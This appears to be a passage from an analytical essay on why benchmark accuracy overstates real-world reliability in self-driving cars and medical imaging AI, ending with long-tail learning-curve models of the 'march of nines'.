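This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. To measure the death rate rather than put a limit on it, a developer has to count deaths, and the margin of error after x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. A margin of 20% therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the hundred cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take 400 years. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion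 if they were 5% safer.

Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes fewer miles. By the same formula, a developer could show that its cars match the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one. For reported crashes, it would need 1.6 million miles. By the end of 2015, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death. Under the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a death rate as high as about 200 times the human one. The early road results were reasonable evidence about minor collisions but little evidence that the cars would save lives.

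In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) called the RAND calculation dated and listed several objections. Every software update might invalidate the miles driven before it, and updates may come weekly. Every change in the cars' surroundings might do the same. The human death rate varies a lot with circumstances, so it is hard to establish, and companies can choose a flattering comparison, for instance by comparing cars that drive only in easy conditions with an average that includes difficult ones. He also thinks the overall rate leaves out things that determine whether people accept the cars, such as negligent driving or a shift in risk from one group to another, since a fleet could reduce deaths overall while killing more pedestrians.

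Kalra and Paddock had anticipated the problem that the human death rate changes, having fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The objection about updates is more damaging, because the formula treats all n miles as trials of one system. Most of the software presumably stays the same from one week to the next, so miles driven before an update still count for something, but engineers have to judge how much. If those miles counted for nothing, a company that updates its software every week would have to drive the full 275 million miles within the week. In either case, the objection only raises the number of miles needed.

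### From errors per decision to failures per hour

The obvious way to get from errors per image to failures per trip is to multiply.

A perception system that gets 0.1% of its decisions wrong is much more accurate than any ImageNet winner. If a car's system made ten decisions a second with that error rate, and the errors were independent, it would make an error about every 100 seconds, or 36 an hour. At 25 miles per hour, the car would make 1,440 decisions per mile. If every error killed someone, it could make no more than one error in about 130 billion decisions to match the death rate from human driving.

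No perception system is remotely that good, and yet driverless taxis carry passengers every day. The multiplication is misleading in several ways.

For one thing, errors cluster. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture, so a system that misses a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume in one frame will probably miss them in the next one too. The same 0.1% error rate could mean 30 misses in a row every 50 minutes. That is much rarer than an error every 100 seconds, but much more dangerous, because the car travels 110 feet in the three seconds the misses last.

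Cars also track objects over time, which corrects many isolated errors. If a cyclist is visible in frames one to four and again in frame six, the tracking software can fill in her position in frame five. If errors were independent, a run of five misses would start at one decision in a million billion, and tracking would nearly solve the problem. But tracking helps much less when the system misses her in 30 frames in a row.

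Most errors are harmless. A car that mistakes a van for a lorry, or overlooks a parked car on the far side of the road, will usually drive as it would have anyway. ImageNet's score counts every mistake equally, which is fine for a contest, but someone running a taxi service needs to know which mistakes cause harm.

To convert an error rate per decision into crashes per mile, an engineer would have to know how long runs of errors last, how many of them get past the tracking, and how many of those end in a crash. Each of these could plausibly change the answer by a factor of a hundred, and a test on separate photographs measures none of them, so two systems with identical scores could have very different safety records. The conversion is simpler in radiology, where each reading of an X-ray is a single use and a wrong reading affects one patient.

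## Medical imaging in tests and in hospitals

The second premise was that the test cases resemble those the system will be used on. Medical imaging allows an unusually direct check of this, because researchers can run a trained network, unchanged, on X-rays from another hospital. If it does worse there, the cause must be a difference in the images, the patients or the labels.

### CheXNet and four radiologists

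In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained the Stanford system on an enlarged version of Wang and colleagues' collection, with 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer and shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels. No patient appeared in both the training set and the test set. The network reached an AUC of 0.77 for pneumonia when scored against labels from the written reports, while Wang and colleagues had reached 0.63 earlier the same year.

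To compare CheXNet with people, the team had four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience label 420 X-rays from the collection. Nobody knew for certain which patients had pneumonia, so the team scored each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet, and scored CheXNet against all four radiologists. The F1 score for two readers is the number of X-rays that both call pneumonia, divided by the average number that each calls pneumonia. CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387. The difference was barely statistically significant, and one radiologist outscored CheXNet with 0.442.

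These scores are low. If two radiologists each diagnosed pneumonia in 100 X-rays, a score of 0.387 would mean that they agreed on only about 39 of them. CheXNet agreed with the radiologists slightly more often than a typical radiologist agreed with the other readers. A network could do this by learning the average reader's habits, without being better at identifying who was ill.

The radiologists also had less information than they would at work. They had no patient history and saw only a frontal view, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses also need a side view. Rajpurkar and colleagues listed both limitations. All 420 X-rays came from the same archive as the training data, so the comparison did not test how well CheXNet would work at another hospital. Stanford's announcement, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (Kubota, 2017), came out two days after the paper.

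### The same network in other hospitals

A year later, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and tested it across three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had supplied the original data; Mount Sinai in New York; and a network in Indiana. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

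| Training X-rays from | New patients from the same source | Patients from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

Three of the five drops were too large to be chance. The two smaller drops, both in Indiana, are inconclusive because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

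The network in the bottom row, which had larger and more varied training data, scored 0.931 on the pooled patients but only 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone. It got the rest of its pooled score from telling the two hospitals apart, which helped because pneumonia was on the label of 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1% of NIH's. The rates differed partly because most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too ill to go to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels also counted pneumonias that a report mentioned only as a possibility.

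In the pooled test set, roughly nine in ten of the X-rays showing pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and eight in ten of the others came from NIH. AUC measures only how often a model ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one scores well without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that this rule has an AUC of 0.861, higher than the network's AUC on X-rays from either hospital alone.

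They also trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. When the researchers divided images into 49 squares, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so the network didn't need the token.

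Training a network for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The researchers noticed only when they went back to the images that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

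To measure how much a network would rely on such differences, Zech and colleagues assembled samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641. The shortcut raised the test score by 0.16 and apparently made the network worse at other hospitals, although the Indiana figures are imprecise. On ImageNet, models had kept their ranking when tested on new photographs, but here the network with the higher test score was apparently the worse one to use at another hospital.

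Suppose a hospital used a fixed threshold meant to catch 95% of pneumonias. The network in the bottom row of the table would wrongly flag 29% of the patients without pneumonia on the pooled test and 77% in Indiana. Only about one in 77 of the patients flagged in Indiana would have the disease.

Even a test at another hospital would not reveal some shortcuts. Many of the NIH X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung, and it would score well at every hospital because they all use such tubes. It would miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department with a collapsed lung and have not yet had a tube inserted.

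### COVID-19 and the limits of pooled data

Researchers repeated the pooling mistake in a more extreme form in 2020, when they rushed to build systems to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Few hospitals had many cases, so a typical team took X-rays of COVID patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another. A network trained on such data can get every answer right by recognising which collection each X-ray came from.

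The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, describes how Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and their adviser Su-In Lee used the published method to train networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They audited hundreds of models in all, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The networks did very well on held-out images from the original collections, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. The team then used software that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the output. It often highlighted text markers, the corners of the picture or the patient's position, sometimes instead of the lungs. Networks trained on a second dataset, from a single region, did no better on images from elsewhere.

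*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* describes a network trained on images of COVID patients and on images of healthy people from the NIH collection. When the healthy images came from a different collection, the network still detected 96% of the COVID cases, but it also diagnosed COVID in practically every healthy person. This is what we would expect if it had learned to identify healthy people by the look of NIH images.

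These failures were typical of the field. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites a systematic review of the models published in 2020, which found none fit for clinical use. Of the 62 papers the reviewers examined in detail, 48 tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Sixteen drew their comparison patients from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, so a network could do well by distinguishing adults from children.

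DeGrave thought doctors rarely or never relied on these systems, because they had laboratory tests for COVID. At least one system, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though perhaps only for research. The episode is good evidence of how flawed a system can be despite a high test score, but weaker evidence about commercial products, whose makers had more time and had to satisfy a regulator.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

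We would expect a shortcut in the training data to cause the same flaw in every network trained on those data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that training can also produce flaws that differ between networks.

Researchers trained ten copies of a Google system that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. All ten learned from the same photographs and differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. They scored about the same on the standard test of 3,712 images. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their scores varied more than the smaller sample could explain. The probabilities from two of the copies were almost equally accurate on each of the four familiar camera types but differed markedly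 on the new one.

The usual test could not have distinguished these copies, because it contained nothing they disagreed on. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training process underspecified, meaning that many different networks fit the data and pass the test equally well. If a vendor retrains a product that a hospital has already checked, the new version may behave differently on that hospital's cameras even if it gets the same score.

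Products from different companies vary widely in accuracy. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, in Retinal Physician, describes a test of seven retinopathy algorithms on 311,604 images of 23,724 American veterans. The algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders. They correctly cleared between 60% and 84% of healthy patients, according to Retina Today. Many algorithms of this type had equalled or beaten experts on earlier tests, so a clinic relying on those results could easily have bought one that missed about half its patients with the disease.

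### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, who may take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's system could give a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics and interviewed them about it.

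The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject poor ones, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses wasted time retaking photographs of eyes they believed were healthy. The system also had to upload every picture, and one nurse said she had screened only ten patients in two hours because her clinic's internet was slow.

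The system read the images well, although people often cite Beede's study as a case of medical AI failing outside the laboratory. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. For retinopathy that threatened the patient's sight, the system's accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 93.5% for the specialists who checked its work. The system caught 91% of these cases and the specialists caught 85%, with about the same rate of false alarms. Beede's fieldwork ran alongside a study of the system's performance, presumably this one.

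The clinics' photographs differed from the training photographs, contrary to the premise. But because the system could refuse an image, the result was often an extra appointment instead of a wrong diagnosis. The team reduced this burden without changing the network. They arranged for eye specialists to review the rejected images with the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

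### Clear-cut cases

Even when the test images come from the hospital where the system will be used, the patients in the test may be easier to diagnose than the patients the hospital normally sees. People who build medical test sets want labels they can trust. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, they usually require two or three experts to agree on the diagnosis, or a tissue sample to confirm it, and they leave out dark, blurred or oddly angled images. This removes many of the cases that doctors also find difficult.

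Medical researchers call the resulting error spectrum bias, because the test covers only part of the spectrum of patients. Suppose a system catches 95% of obvious pneumonias and 60% of faint ones. If nine in ten pneumonias in the test are obvious, it will catch 91.5% overall. In a hospital where half are faint, the same system will catch 77.5%. The mix of patients also affects false alarms. A system may rarely mistake healthy lungs for pneumonia but often mistake scarred lungs for it, and a test set of pneumonias and healthy volunteers would not reveal this. Scores on the rebuilt versions of ImageNet similarly depended on the choice of photographs.

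Louis Plesner and colleagues in Denmark avoided the bias by using 2,040 consecutive adult chest X-rays from four hospitals. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023) gives the results for four commercial tools and 72 radiologists. The tools missed about as many findings as the radiologists but raised more false alarms. The tools were right 56–86% of the time when they reported a collapsed lung, compared with 96% for the radiologists. They were right only 40–50% of the time when they reported airspace disease, the cloudy pattern that pneumonia produces.

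Half of these patients were 72 or older, and many had several health problems. Of those without airspace disease, a quarter had four or more other findings, and the tools raised the most false alarms in this group. All four tools labelled scarring as airspace disease in one patient and a fold of skin as a collapsed lung in another.

The radiologists in the Danish study had the patients' histories and earlier scans, which the tools couldn't use, so the study doesn't show that people see more in a single image than the tools do. In the CheXNet comparison, the radiologists didn't have that information. A hospital deciding whether to let software work alone needs a comparison like the Danish one, because its own radiologists will have the patient's file.

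### Mammograms and the people who read them

Hospitals had already had a similar experience with mammograms, the breast X-rays used to look for cancer. In the 1990s, companies developed software that marked suspicious areas, and in trials radiologists did better with it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998. From 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms.

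Mousa cites several large studies of what followed. One covered 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a review of trials and studies, the software led doctors to call back 10% more women without raising the detection rate, whereas a second human reader found more cancers with slightly fewer callbacks. Medicare stopped paying extra for use of the software in 2018.

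The software was crude by later standards, but its effect on the people using it was also part of the problem. In a 2004 experiment, 20 specialists who read mammograms with the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same films without the marks found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, apparently because readers took the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer. A 2011 review found that clinicians who received wrong advice from such systems were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than clinicians who received no advice.

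The usual argument for keeping a person as the fallback is weaker if that person relies on the software. If the software misses 20% of cancers and the reader misses 30%, together they miss only 6%, provided their misses are independent. But if readers relax whenever the software finds nothing, they tend to miss the same cancers that it does. A reader who relied on it completely would miss at least 20%. This effect can go undetected in a laboratory test because people behave differently when they know they are being tested. One study of 27 mammogram readers found essentially no correlation between how well they did on a standard test set and how well they did on real patients.

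Newer software has done much better in a trial with real patients. The trial, in Sweden, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each scan without it. False alarms were no more common with AI, and interim results had shown that it reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

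Because the trial took place in ordinary screening, neither spectrum bias nor laboratory behaviour can explain the result. The improvement is valuable but modest. The share of cancers missed at screening fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%, far short of the tenfold reduction needed to add a nine of reliability. Radiologists remained involved, so the trial did not test the software working alone. A British trial enrolling 700,000 women should give more precise estimates.

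*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that bears more directly on autonomous reading. Researchers ran a commercial system on 30,724 past examinations. They calculated that sending radiologists only the scans it rated high-risk would have cut their reading by about 70%, but the screening programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers it found at screening. Because the study used old scans, it can't show whether radiologists would read differently if they saw only high-risk ones.

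### Software that works alone

The FDA has authorised at least one imaging system, IDx-DR, to give results that no physician has checked. Like Google's system, it looks for diabetic retinopathy. Most imaging software in America has an easier route to approval. If a doctor will still read the scan, the maker only has to show that its product matches tools already on the market. For software that works without a doctor, the maker must also show that it will reject blurred images, images from unfamiliar scanners and any other input it can't assess reliably.

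IDx-DR could meet that standard because its makers had restricted the patients and images it handled and given it an easy fallback. The patient must be an adult who has not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. The clinic must supply two photographs centred on the correct part of the retina, each at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the picture, the software stops and refers the patient to an eye specialist. It also checks for only one disease, whereas someone reading a chest X-ray has to notice anything that might be wrong.

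These limits also made it possible for the vendor to promise to cover a clinic's damages from a wrong result, provided the clinic followed the conditions on the label. But the same limits mean that patients with poor photographs get no result, which was the main complaint in Thailand.

Most radiology software is equally narrow, which makes it hard to replace a radiologist by combining models. The FDA has cleared more than 700 models, but each typically looks for one finding in one type of scan. About 60% deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for a minority of the scans that American hospitals do. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work. A model can also misread things it wasn't built to detect. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

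Radiologists disagree about how far autonomous reading should go. At their society's annual meeting in December 2025, Klenske reported, Warren Gefter called fully autonomous reading of chest X-rays "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future", because software lacks the reasoning and context that complex cases need. Saurabh Jha replied that doctors now order many chest X-rays just to check the position of a tube, and that this check doesn't require a medical degree. He added that checking every result defeats the purpose of using AI. The two were partly talking about different patients. Gefter's objection is strongest for patients like those in the Danish study, while Jha's argument is strongest when the X-ray only needs to show whether a tube is in the right place.

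Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, reports on software used as an extra check on 494,688 routine chest X-rays from 41 hospitals in Central and Eastern Europe. The software flagged possible abnormalities, radiologists reviewed them, and 4,288 examinations led to follow-up. Doctors found 209 previously undiagnosed cancers, about one for every 20 follow-ups. The technology chief of Carebot, a Czech medical AI company, presented the results. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of these cancers radiologists would have found anyway. Software can be useful as an extra check even if 19 out of 20 follow-ups find no new cancer, but the same rate would be alarming if its output were the final diagnosis.

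### Errors, rules and the rest of the job

Demand for radiologists has not fallen. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than in 2024. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, over 48% higher than in 2015, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high.

Some of this is unrelated to how well software reads images. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting scans, and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, talking to other doctors and teaching. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. Cheaper reading can also increase the number of scans, as Hinton later acknowledged. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive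 with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%.

None of this explains why radiologists still read nearly all the scans. One possible explanation is that the software was good enough, but insurance and regulation held it back. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Without cover, a hospital can't risk letting software sign its reports. A company that retrains its model also has to get approval again, so the products on the market lag behind the best research.

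Tools that assist a radiologist face few of these barriers, yet a 2024 investigation estimated that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun to pilot or deploy it in radiology reported a high degree of success. These figures suggest that the rules aren't the main obstacle, but the evidence is limited because a tool saves little time when the rules still require a radiologist to read the scan. Adoption also depends on money. The old mammography software came to be used on three-quarters of American mammograms while Medicare paid for it, although it didn't help patients.

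The rules are also partly a response to the errors. Insurers worry that one faulty algorithm could harm many patients at once, and the pneumonia network in Indiana shows how that could happen. It flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia, an error a radiologist would not start making after moving to a new hospital. The approval rule for retrained models also looks reasonable, because D'Amour and colleagues' ten copies scored alike but behaved differently. Neither the regulator nor the insurers prevented the use of IDx-DR when its makers could show where it worked and were willing to pay for its mistakes.

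For chest X-rays, the software's errors seem enough to explain the delay, at least until 2023. Even with no regulator and no insurers, a Danish hospital that relied on those four tools would have found that at least half of their reports of airspace disease were wrong. For mammograms, Google's system, introduced in 2020, found slightly more cancers than human readers in a test on British data, with fewer false alarms. But according to *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*, Google's system has still not been used to diagnose current patients. Given these results and the Swedish trial's, the rules and the slow work of fitting software into screening programmes probably now delay automated mammogram reading more than the software's errors do.

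## Rare situations and the cost of each further nine

Each further nine of reliability requires cutting the error rate tenfold, or halving it about 3.3 times. At ImageNet's early pace of one halving every 20 months, a system would gain a nine every five and a half years. The third premise is that developers can keep up this pace until the system is good enough to use. By then, most of the remaining errors may come from rare situations, and the pace depends on how many kinds of rare situations there are.

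### A model of unseen situations

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) analysed a model to explain why the errors of neural networks fall so slowly as their training data grows. In this model, every situation belongs to a type. The system fails on any type it has seen no example of, and gets a type right every time after seeing one example.

A type with frequency p has a chance of (1 − p)^n of not turning up in n observations. The failure rate is the chance that the next situation belongs to a type the system hasn't met:

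failure rate = the sum, over all types, of p × (1 − p)^n

If there are K equally common types, p is 1/K for each, and the sum is (1 − 1/K)^n, or about e^(−n/K). The sum falls to a tenth of its value each time n grows by K × ln 10, or about 2.3K, so each further nine requires the same number of extra observations.

Each further nine takes far more data if some types of situation are much rarer than others. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common type is proportional to i^(−a), where a is above 1 so that the frequencies have a finite sum. After n observations, the system has met most of the types that are more common than about one in n, which are roughly the first n^(1/a) types. The remaining types have a combined frequency of roughly n^(−(a−1)/a), which is the failure rate. To cut it tenfold, developers have to multiply the data by 10^(a/(a−1)). If a is 2, each nine takes 100 times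 as much data as the one before. If a is 1.2, rare types make up more of the total, and each nine takes a million times as much.

Some cases fall in between. Hutter shows that if the frequencies fall exponentially, for instance if each type is half as common as the one before, the failure rate falls roughly as 1/n, so each further nine takes about ten times as much data.

### Two tasks that both score 99%

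The table shows how many items each of two hypothetical cameras has to see to reach a given success rate. The first has to name the products in a shop that sells 1,000 of them, all equally popular. The second has to name the items handed in at a lost-property office, where a is 2, so 61% of the items are umbrellas, 15% are phones, 7% are gloves, and the list never ends.

| Success rate | Shop | Lost-property office |
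| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2,300 | 48 |
| 99% | 4,600 | 4,800 |
| 99.9% | 6,900 | 480,000 |
| 99.99% | 9,200 | 48 million |

The two cameras reach 99% after almost the same number of items. If that took each a month, the shop's camera would reach 99.9% two weeks later, while the lost-property camera would need another eight years.

An investor who saw both cameras demonstrated early on would probably back the wrong one. After 48 items, the lost-property camera is right 90% of the time, mostly because it can recognize umbrellas, while the shop's camera has been shown fewer than 5% of the products.

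### Estimating the unseen share

While breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a type not seen before. Their estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. It works because a past observation picked at random would have been new, had it come last, only if its type appeared nowhere else in the record.

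After 4,800 items, the lost-property office will have recorded about 48 types exactly once, so the estimate is 48/4,800, or 1%. The shop will have recorded about 46 products exactly once after 4,600 items, which also gives 1%. But the shop will have recorded about 990 products in total, most of them several times, while the lost-property office will have recorded only about 95 types, half of them once. A developer could notice this difference at 99% and expect the next nine to take many more items in the lost-property office.

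The Good-Turing estimate is most dependable when the distribution has a long tail. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues studied the ratio of the estimate to the true unseen share in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018). The ratio approaches 1 as observations accumulate if frequencies follow a power law, like those in the lost-property office, but it may not if they fall exponentially. Mossel and Ohannessian proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) that no method works for every distribution, so any estimate of the unseen share needs some assumption about the types nobody has seen.

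In driving, the estimate also depends on how someone decides what counts as a type of situation. A cyclist carrying a ladder could be a new type or just another cyclist.

We can't safely avoid this problem by working out a from a system's learning curve, the graph of its error against the amount of data. Large neural networks tend to improve more slowly than n^(−1/2), which in this model would mean that a is below 2 and each nine takes more than 100 times the data. But in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, Novikov (2026) warns against inferring the cause from the curve and shows that at least two other mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, one of which is averaging over learners that improve at different speeds. A slowly falling curve is therefore compatible with a long tail of situations but doesn't prove that there is one.

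### Fixing failures one at a time

Companies can test self-driving cars on the road by driving until something goes wrong, fixing the cause and driving on. In a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman argued that this might never make a car safe enough. He gave a numerical example in a talk later that year, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018).

Imagine two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and that each drive a billion test miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. Its engineers will see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Its engineers will see about 1% of them, and fixing those will raise the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

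Both cars fit the model in which all types are equally common, so Koopman's point doesn't depend on a power law. By the 2.3K rule, the car with 100 kinds of surprise gains a nine every 230 million miles, and the car with 100,000 kinds gains one every 230 billion. A fleet of 1,800 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover the shorter distance in seven months and the longer one in nearly six centuries. These miles are for making a car safer, whereas RAND's 275 million miles were for demonstrating that a car is already as safe as a human driver.

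"Ceiling" is a slight exaggeration, because every fix still helps a little and a larger fleet finds more surprises. The example also assumes that fixing one kind of surprise doesn't help with the others. But it shows why two cars with the same failure rate can have very different prospects for improvement, even if their engineers are equally good.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman added that a situation can be new even if everything in it is familiar. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, a car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. A system could have seen thousands of pedestrians, poles and stop signs without learning the difference. Because of combinations like this, there are far more types of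 situation than types of object.

Koopman thinks companies have in practice given up on catching every rare case, because they employ remote staff to help cars that get stuck. That seems too strong. Remote staff are evidence that the cars still meet situations they can't handle, but a company might well hire them even if it expected to need fewer every year. Koopman also defines an edge case as anything the training data covered too thinly. He says every mistake not caused by faulty equipment is an edge case by definition, which means no accident could count as evidence against his view.

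His argument for remote help is stronger. In the model, an unfamiliar situation always leads to a failure. A car that recognises nine out of ten unfamiliar situations, and safely stops or asks for help, has a tenth as many failures as one that never does. This adds a full nine of reliability, which would otherwise take 100 times the data in the lost-property office example. Recognising these situations is hard, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in them. The remote worker also needs time, perhaps tens of seconds, to understand what is happening, and can make mistakes.

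### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In about 2014, he rode in one of Google's cars on what he calls a perfect demonstration drive, and he thought the technology was very close. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he is now "very unimpressed by demos". He said a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine in a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". He thinks his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years.

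If work means collecting observations, Karpathy is describing the shop, where each nine takes another 2,300 items. With a long tail, each nine takes many times more data than the last. But a company that is growing also collects data faster every year. If its total stock of data grows by a constant factor g each year, then

years per nine = (a/(a − 1)) / log₁₀ g

and this doesn't depend on how many nines the system already has. Each nine takes the same calendar time, as Karpathy remembers it, although it takes far more data.

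| a | Data multiplied by, for each nine | Years per nine if data doubles yearly | Years per nine if data grows tenfold yearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 32 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 10 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 6 |

Two or three nines in five years is one every 20 to 30 months. If a were 2 and data were all that mattered, Tesla's stock of data would have had to grow between 6 and 16 times a year. A company that starts with little data can grow it that fast at first, but probably not for long. Once a fleet stops growing and drives the same distance every year, the time needed for each further nine rises as steeply as the data needed. So a team could gain several nines at a steady pace, expect the next one at the same pace, and be badly wrong.

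Karpathy's figure is a rough recollection ("I don't know what it is"), and he didn't say what he was counting. His team also improved its methods during those years, so the figure doesn't measure *a*. It does suggest that progress was faster at Tesla than on ImageNet, but still slow for anyone who needed four or five more nines.

### Generalisation and retraining

The model's least realistic assumption is that a system always fails on a type it hasn't seen. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, because his learner only memorises. Real networks often get new cases right because these resemble familiar ones. Better methods can also get more out of the same data, as they did on ImageNet.

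How much this helps depends on whether generalisation improves as the data grows. Suppose the lost-property camera correctly identifies nine out of ten items of types it has never seen. Its failure rate is then a tenth of the original at every stage, which puts it one nine ahead of the table, but each further nine still takes 100 times as much data. That multiple falls only if the share of these items it identifies correctly keeps rising.

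A system can improve a lot if its data follow rules it can discover. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with artificial data generated by several layers of hidden rules. A network trained on such data does badly until it has enough examples to infer the rules. Its error then drops steeply because it can handle combinations it has never seen. Driving is presumably somewhat like this. Someone who understands what road workers do can interpret a hand-held stop sign on a street they have never visited.

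Patel made a similar objection to Karpathy. He suggested that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into robust perception and some common sense, which today's large general models already have. Putting such a model into a new line of work might then be more like taking a working self-driving car to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy agreed that the newer models generalise better, but he wasn't sure how much they provide "for free", and said they still make mistakes and have many gaps. Neither offered a measurement. How much the models provide for free matters because it determines whether better models only start a nine or two ahead or also need less work for each nine after that.

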